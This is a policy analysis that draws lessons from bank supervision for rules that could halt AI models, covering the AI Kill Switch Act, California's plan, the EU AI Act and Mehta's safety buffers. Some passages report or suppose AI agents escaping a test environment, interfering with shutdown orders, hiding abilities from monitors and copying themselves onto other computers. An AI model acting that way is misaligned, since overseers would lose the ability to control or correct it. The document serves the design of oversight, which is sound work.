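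A supervisor can delay closing a bank if the FDIC agrees that another action would better protect the insurance fund, but it must record its reasons and reconsider the decision every 90 days. After about nine months, a bank still below the capital threshold must normally go into receivership unless the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

Fear of blame tempts supervisors to wait, and these duties reduce that temptation. A supervisor who closes a bank can point to the law and so takes less blame for the decision. The same law requires an agency's inspector general to investigate when a failure causes a large loss, which makes waiting more likely to bring blame. Inspectors general wrote the reports on IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Signature.

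The duty to act depends only on capital, however. If a bank has enough capital but behaves recklessly, the supervisor may treat it as one category lower but does not have to. The problem with AI resembles recklessness more than insolvency, so the mandatory part of the rule is harder to copy than the discretionary part.

### Why it seldom forced an early closure

In the calm years before 2008, few banks ran short enough of capital to test the rule. In the years that followed, every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money, according to *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

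The main reason is that banks report losses late. Suppose the bank in the example had not yet written down another $30 million of bad loans. When its reported capital reached $17 million, it would be insolvent by $13 million. At the failed banks that Correia and colleagues studied, the insurer lost an average of 22 percent of assets, although the law calls for closure while capital still equals 2 percent of assets. Selling a failed bank's assets always costs something, but losses that large suggest that many of the banks had been insolvent for some time.

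A rule can require a supervisor to act on a low capital ratio, but the supervisor can still be lenient about how the bank calculates that ratio, as happened at IndyMac. The rule never required action at Washington Mutual or Silicon Valley Bank because their reported capital stayed above the limits.

The rule seems to have ended the worst practice of the 1980s, leaving S&Ls open for years when they were insolvent even by their own books. To make the rule take effect earlier, the Government Accountability Office recommended that supervisors consider adding triggers tied to unsafe practices. Fast loan growth, a useful early sign of failure, could be another trigger.

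### The least-cost rule

The 1991 law also restricted how the FDIC deals with a bank that has failed. *“Least-Cost” Resolution* (Kress, 2026) traces the FDIC's choices, which show how much the wording of a rule can matter. From 1950, the FDIC could prop up an open bank only if the bank was essential to its community. In more than thirty years, it did so in eight of 176 failures and rescues. In 1982 Congress allowed such help whenever it would cost less than liquidating the bank, and the FDIC used it 24 times in the next five years. Many more banks were in trouble by then, but the looser standard must have made it easier to approve help.

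By 1991 the insurance fund had halved in three years, and the FDIC had been protecting more than 99 percent of uninsured deposits in failed banks. Congress therefore required the FDIC to handle each bank failure by the cheapest possible method, where previously it could choose any method cheaper than liquidation. The FDIC can depart from the cheapest method only under the systemic risk exception.

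Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, thinks Congress should repeal the requirement. His main example is the sale of First Republic. JPMorgan Chase held more than 12 percent of the country's deposits, and a bank above 10 percent ordinarily may not buy another, but an exception for failed banks let it bid. Its offer would cost the fund about $13 billion. According to a letter from two senators, the next best bid, reportedly from the much smaller PNC, might have cost only about $1 billion more. The requirement kept the FDIC from weighing that difference against the danger of making the world's most systemically important bank even larger.

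The FDIC's estimates may not even be accurate enough to identify the cheapest bid. During 2023 its estimate for Silicon Valley Bank changed by almost $6 billion, six times the reported gap between the bids for First Republic. Kress also points out that banks pay for the fund, so taxpayers don't directly bear its losses.

Regulators might have chosen JPMorgan even without the rule, which weakens his example. Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, feared that weekend that selling to a different bank would cause more instability. Repealing the rule would also give the FDIC back the discretion it used before 1991 to protect nearly every uninsured depositor. Still, the sale is a warning to anyone designing a similar rule for AI, because the rule forced a decision by counting only one cost and left the next supervisor with a very large bank that is harder to close.

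### Plans for closing the largest banks

A regulator can't easily obey a rule to close a bank if nobody knows how to close it. Since the 2010 reforms, the largest American banks have therefore had to write resolution plans, or living wills. A plan identifies the services that must continue if the bank fails, the parts of the company that provide them, and how to sell or wind down the rest. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agree that a plan is not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can require the bank to hold more capital, restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses.

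They have used some of these powers. In April 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks, including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. In December, after Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan, they barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies. The agencies lifted the restrictions the following spring, after the bank submitted a better plan.

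Regulators find it harder to use a plan than to write one. The Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but they arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that carrying out the plan would have risked an international financial crisis. The sale may well have been the safer choice at the time. But officials have good reason not to want to be the first to use such a plan on a giant bank, which makes a threat to use it hard to believe.

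### The Wells Fargo growth cap

Supervisors kept a serious sanction on Wells Fargo, a very large bank, for more than seven years. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. Over the same period, JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

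Wells Fargo stayed open under the cap, so the cap did not create the danger officials had feared from revoking HSBC's license. Shareholders bore most of the cost, and customers the bank could not serve could usually go elsewhere. When businesses needed emergency loans during the pandemic in 2020, the Federal Reserve excluded those loans from the cap rather than lifting it.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo also reversed the usual effect of indecision. A bank normally stays open while its supervisor puts off closing it, but the cap stayed in place until the Federal Reserve decided to lift it. To do that, officials had to declare that the bank had reformed, and they would have shared the blame if another scandal followed.

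The cap doesn't show that supervisors can act early, because the misconduct had gone on for years before they imposed it. It also depended on total assets, which are easy to measure. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on the computing power it can use to train new models, or the number of customers who can use an existing model.

### What a rule for AI would need

The banking record suggests that the trigger for an AI rule should respond before harm occurs and be outside the developer's control, although applying that record to AI is an inference. Capital fails both criteria, because it falls late and the bank helps calculate it. An AI rule could be triggered when a model fails an outside evaluator's test, or when agents escape the limits of an experiment. A developer's refusal to let evaluators see a model could also count as a failed test, so that the developer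 would not benefit from hiding evidence.

When the trigger is met, officials should have to act or record why they are waiting. The required action could be less than a halt. For example, a duty to order an independent test within ten days would still prevent officials from delaying unnoticed. They also need measures they would be willing to use, such as limits on growth or on particular abilities, and a plan for keeping essential services running if they have to go further.

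Whether a regulator acts also depends on who makes the decision. Washington Mutual's supervisor depended on fees from the bank, and the officials responsible for Silicon Valley Bank waited for one another to agree. An AI regulator would be better placed to act if its budget did not depend on the companies it supervised, if the person deciding whether to halt a model had not approved its release, and if it were clear which official had the final say. Protecting officials from dismissal would help them resist political pressure, but it would also protect those who were too lenient.

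### Which AI measures are already law?

By early December 2026, European Union law let officials withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. In the United States, the Commerce Department had stretched its export controls to do something similar, but powers written specifically to halt AI models were still proposals.

| Measure | Status | What would set off action | Must officials act? |
|---|---|---|---|
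| EU AI Act | Law | A breach of the rules, or a serious concern about large-scale risk | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, though officials are still setting up the system | Nothing; they cover auditors and do not provide for halts | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Agreed dates | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | A serious incident | No |
| California's November plan | Recommendation | An emergency | No such duty announced |
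| Mehta's safety buffers | Academic proposal for a voluntary trial | Scores and danger tests | Some controls would tighten automatically |

Most of these measures would give officials the power to act without requiring them to use it, as was the case for bank supervisors before 1991.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the bill as one of the few bipartisan proposals on the dangers of advanced AI. By November Congress had two more kill-switch bills, one in the Senate and one from Representative Tom Kean.

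The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off a model's users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. If there were an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

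An incident could be an AI system's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. It could also be interference with a shutdown order, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The trigger based on deaths or damage would come too late, as a fall in a bank's reported capital does. The loss-of-control trigger could come very early, before anyone is harmed, but it is broad enough to cover an AI agent that misunderstands a routine instruction.

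The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing," which makes it uncertain whether it would have covered the events of 2026.

| Episode in 2026 | Would the bill have allowed an order? |
|---|---|
| Flaw in Fable 5, June | Probably not. Researchers had found a weakness, but there was no known incident |
| Hugging Face hack, July | Unclear. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but they had left its controlled environment |
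| Conduct on federal websites, disclosed in September | Probably, if it happened outside a test |

The second row is awkward for the sponsors, who cite the hack as a reason for the bill. They could fix this by stating that a test ends, for legal purposes, when a model escapes from it.

Lieu's case for the bill is stronger on the steps between inaction and a shutdown. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complains that officials had "no graduated options" in June and had to improvise with a trade law. The bill would require an order to be proportionate to the incident. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would make a halt less disruptive, but the bill does not require banks or hospitals to test a backup themselves.

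Choosing the right step would still take technical knowledge. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a Georgetown University research center, explains that officials could intervene anywhere from a single user's connection to an entire data center. They would have to find the source of the incident, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controlled that measure. For example, if an AI agent had copied itself to computers elsewhere, switching off the developer's service might not stop it. Officials might instead need a cloud company or network operator to act.

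The penalties are large but may not be enough to make a company obey an order. A company that defied one could be fined up to $20 million a day, about a quarter of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $82 million a day. The government could also go to court, which would probably worry a large company more.

The bill's main weakness on forbearance is that the secretary "may" order action but never has to. The bill also makes it easier to wait, because the secretary must send Congress a report explaining any order but doesn't have to explain a decision not to give one. Under prompt corrective action, by contrast, a supervisor who leaves a critically undercapitalized bank open has to record the reasons. Congress could copy that by requiring a confidential report whenever the secretary learns of an incident and leaves the model running.

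Once an order exists, however, the bill favors keeping it. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the company loses, so indecision would leave the sanction in place, as with the Wells Fargo cap.

The president can also fire the secretary at will, so a secretary who wanted to halt a model that the president considered vital to competition with China would have little protection.

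### California's plan

On November 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations under which the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while a company trains, releases and operates a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI models to design their own successors.

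These powers need new legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

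Testing during training could reveal a danger before anyone depends on the model, when a halt would be least disruptive, whereas the Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident. The proposed limit on self-improvement is the closest thing in any of these plans to the Wells Fargo cap, because a company could keep serving its customers while the state restricted the activity that might make its models more dangerous. But self-improvement would be much harder to measure than a bank's assets. Engineers use AI for so many ordinary tasks that officials would have to decide when a model had begun to design its successor.

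The announcement does not define an emergency or require the state to act in one. California also has more to lose from a halt than most governments, since many of the leading developers and their highly paid employees are there. Its officials might be lenient to protect the local economy, as state bank examiners seem to have been. Newsom has suggested that Congress adopt the state's framework or use it as a minimum. That would partly address the risk of leniency if a federal agency could act when California did not.

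### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

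Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and examine models directly. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $900 million.

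This law comes closest to the banking model, with an early trigger for closer supervision and several steps before withdrawal. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ calculations today could be matched in two years by one that needs a quarter as many, which would fall below the threshold. The Commission can add models below the threshold, but that again depends on its deciding to act.

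The Commission can also choose whether to withdraw a model, and it may be reluctant to do so. Most of the leading developers are American, and the Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States. European businesses would also lose the service, and those who complained when the US government cut off American models might object if the Commission did the same.

### The White House accord and private supervision

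The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September relies on the companies to supervise themselves. According to the December 2026 Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

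Auditors could still help, because officials would find it harder to claim ignorance if an audit showed that a company had understated a danger. But the accord gives nobody the power to halt a model, and auditors have a reason not to offend clients that can replace them.

A stronger version would be supervised self-regulation, in which a public agency oversees private bodies that do most of the checking. FINRA, a private organization, already writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, and a federal agency can overrule it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more competitive system for AI. As Mehta describes it, governments would license several private regulators, set the results they had to achieve, and audit them. Hadfield also advised California on its November plan.

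Private regulators could probably hire technical experts faster than a government could. Competition would encourage them to find cheaper tests, but it could also encourage them to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays $30 million a year to a regulator with a budget of $200 million. By threatening to leave, the developer puts 15 percent of the regulator's income at risk, about the share that Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor. A government could reduce this danger by collecting the fees itself and assigning regulators to developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. A public agency would still have to order the halt if a developer rejected a private regulator's judgment.

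### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal for models that developers use internally comes closest to copying prompt corrective action, because some controls would tighten without a new decision. Developers with a high score for potential damage or a low score for reliability would have to accept more testing, tighter security or slower deployment. Those whose failure would do the most harm would face the strictest requirements.

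The first score, "effective compute-at-risk," estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

score = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many users and other systems it can reach. A and R range from 0 to 1. A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 would score 40. Giving it access to twice as many systems would raise R to 1 and the score to 80, so a developer would face stricter controls as customers or employees came to rely on the model.

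A second score counts the hours that experts have spent looking for faults, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of fully independent testing counts as 1 with full access to a model's inner workings and as 0.2 with only the public interface. This gives developers a reason to open their models to outsiders. A third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or put it in unfamiliar situations.

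The first score has a weakness that could matter for forbearance. Mehta measures A and R against the most independent and most widely used models in the industry. If a rival released a model twice as independent as any before it, the example model's A would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score from 40 to 20, even though it had not become safer. Judging banks against the average can be fair in a recession that none of them caused, but when AI developers all make their models riskier, the danger comes from their own decisions.

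Mehta partly allows for this with a separate index that tracks how fast the industry's combined score is rising. Controls would tighten during a surge. Officials would keep the final say but would have to respond publicly to the index. Crossing a danger threshold announced in advance could also tighten controls immediately. But the scheme would begin as a voluntary trial, so a developer could presumably leave when the controls became inconvenient.

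### Would automatic triggers halt too much?

The most obvious objection is that a trigger would often be wrong, since most models that fail a test may be safe. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, goes further, arguing that the switch itself would cause a disaster. A sudden shutdown could do great harm if hospitals or power companies had no backup.

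This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns, but a weaker one against automatic testing. In the earlier example, a test flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. A full halt costs $10, including $1 for a month's pause, and each dangerous model would otherwise do $100 of harm. Suppose a second test during the pause identifies 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones.

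| | Halt every flagged model | Pause, then test again |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models halted | 40 | 36 |
| Safe models halted | 95 | 19 |
| Harm prevented | $4,000 | $3,600 |
| Cost of pauses and halts | $1,350 | $630 |
| Net benefit | $2,650 | $2,970 |

The second policy misses four dangerous models but does more good overall because it spares 76 safe ones after a month. If the possible harm were $1,000 instead of $100, the four extra misses would outweigh that benefit, and halting every flagged model would be better. The right automatic step therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

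Developers might also manipulate the trigger, as IndyMac did. A developer could stop training just below a computing limit or train a model to do well on a known test. Sharp thresholds make this more tempting because a tiny change in the figure brings a large reward. Mehta would mostly use scores that change gradually and reflect recent months, so that a developer would gain little by adjusting one result at the last moment. Secret or frequently changed tests and severe penalties for false reports would also help. None of this would eliminate manipulation, but officials who rely entirely on judgment can also be misled.

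The third worry is that a government would use its powers against companies it dislikes. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left unclear who would give the order and when it would be justified. The ruling that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's similar view of the June order: the government already has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

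A published trigger would make favoritism easier to detect, but regulators could still easily favor some companies unless the law also required them to act. Under the Kill Switch Act, a secretary could halt one company after an incident and spare another after the same kind of incident, because the law would permit both decisions. If the secretary had to act in both cases or explain the difference, the halted company would have a much stronger complaint.

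A government could still rewrite the trigger. The bill requires the secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which would keep them current but could also let an administration target a particular developer. Bank regulation has a milder version of this problem. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened their process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026.

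Courts offer some protection, but they are slow. Under the bill, a company would have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review an order, while the June dispute was over in 19 days. If orders expired after a month unless the government gave a judge its evidence, an order issued out of spite would do less harm, but a hesitant official could end a justified halt by doing nothing.
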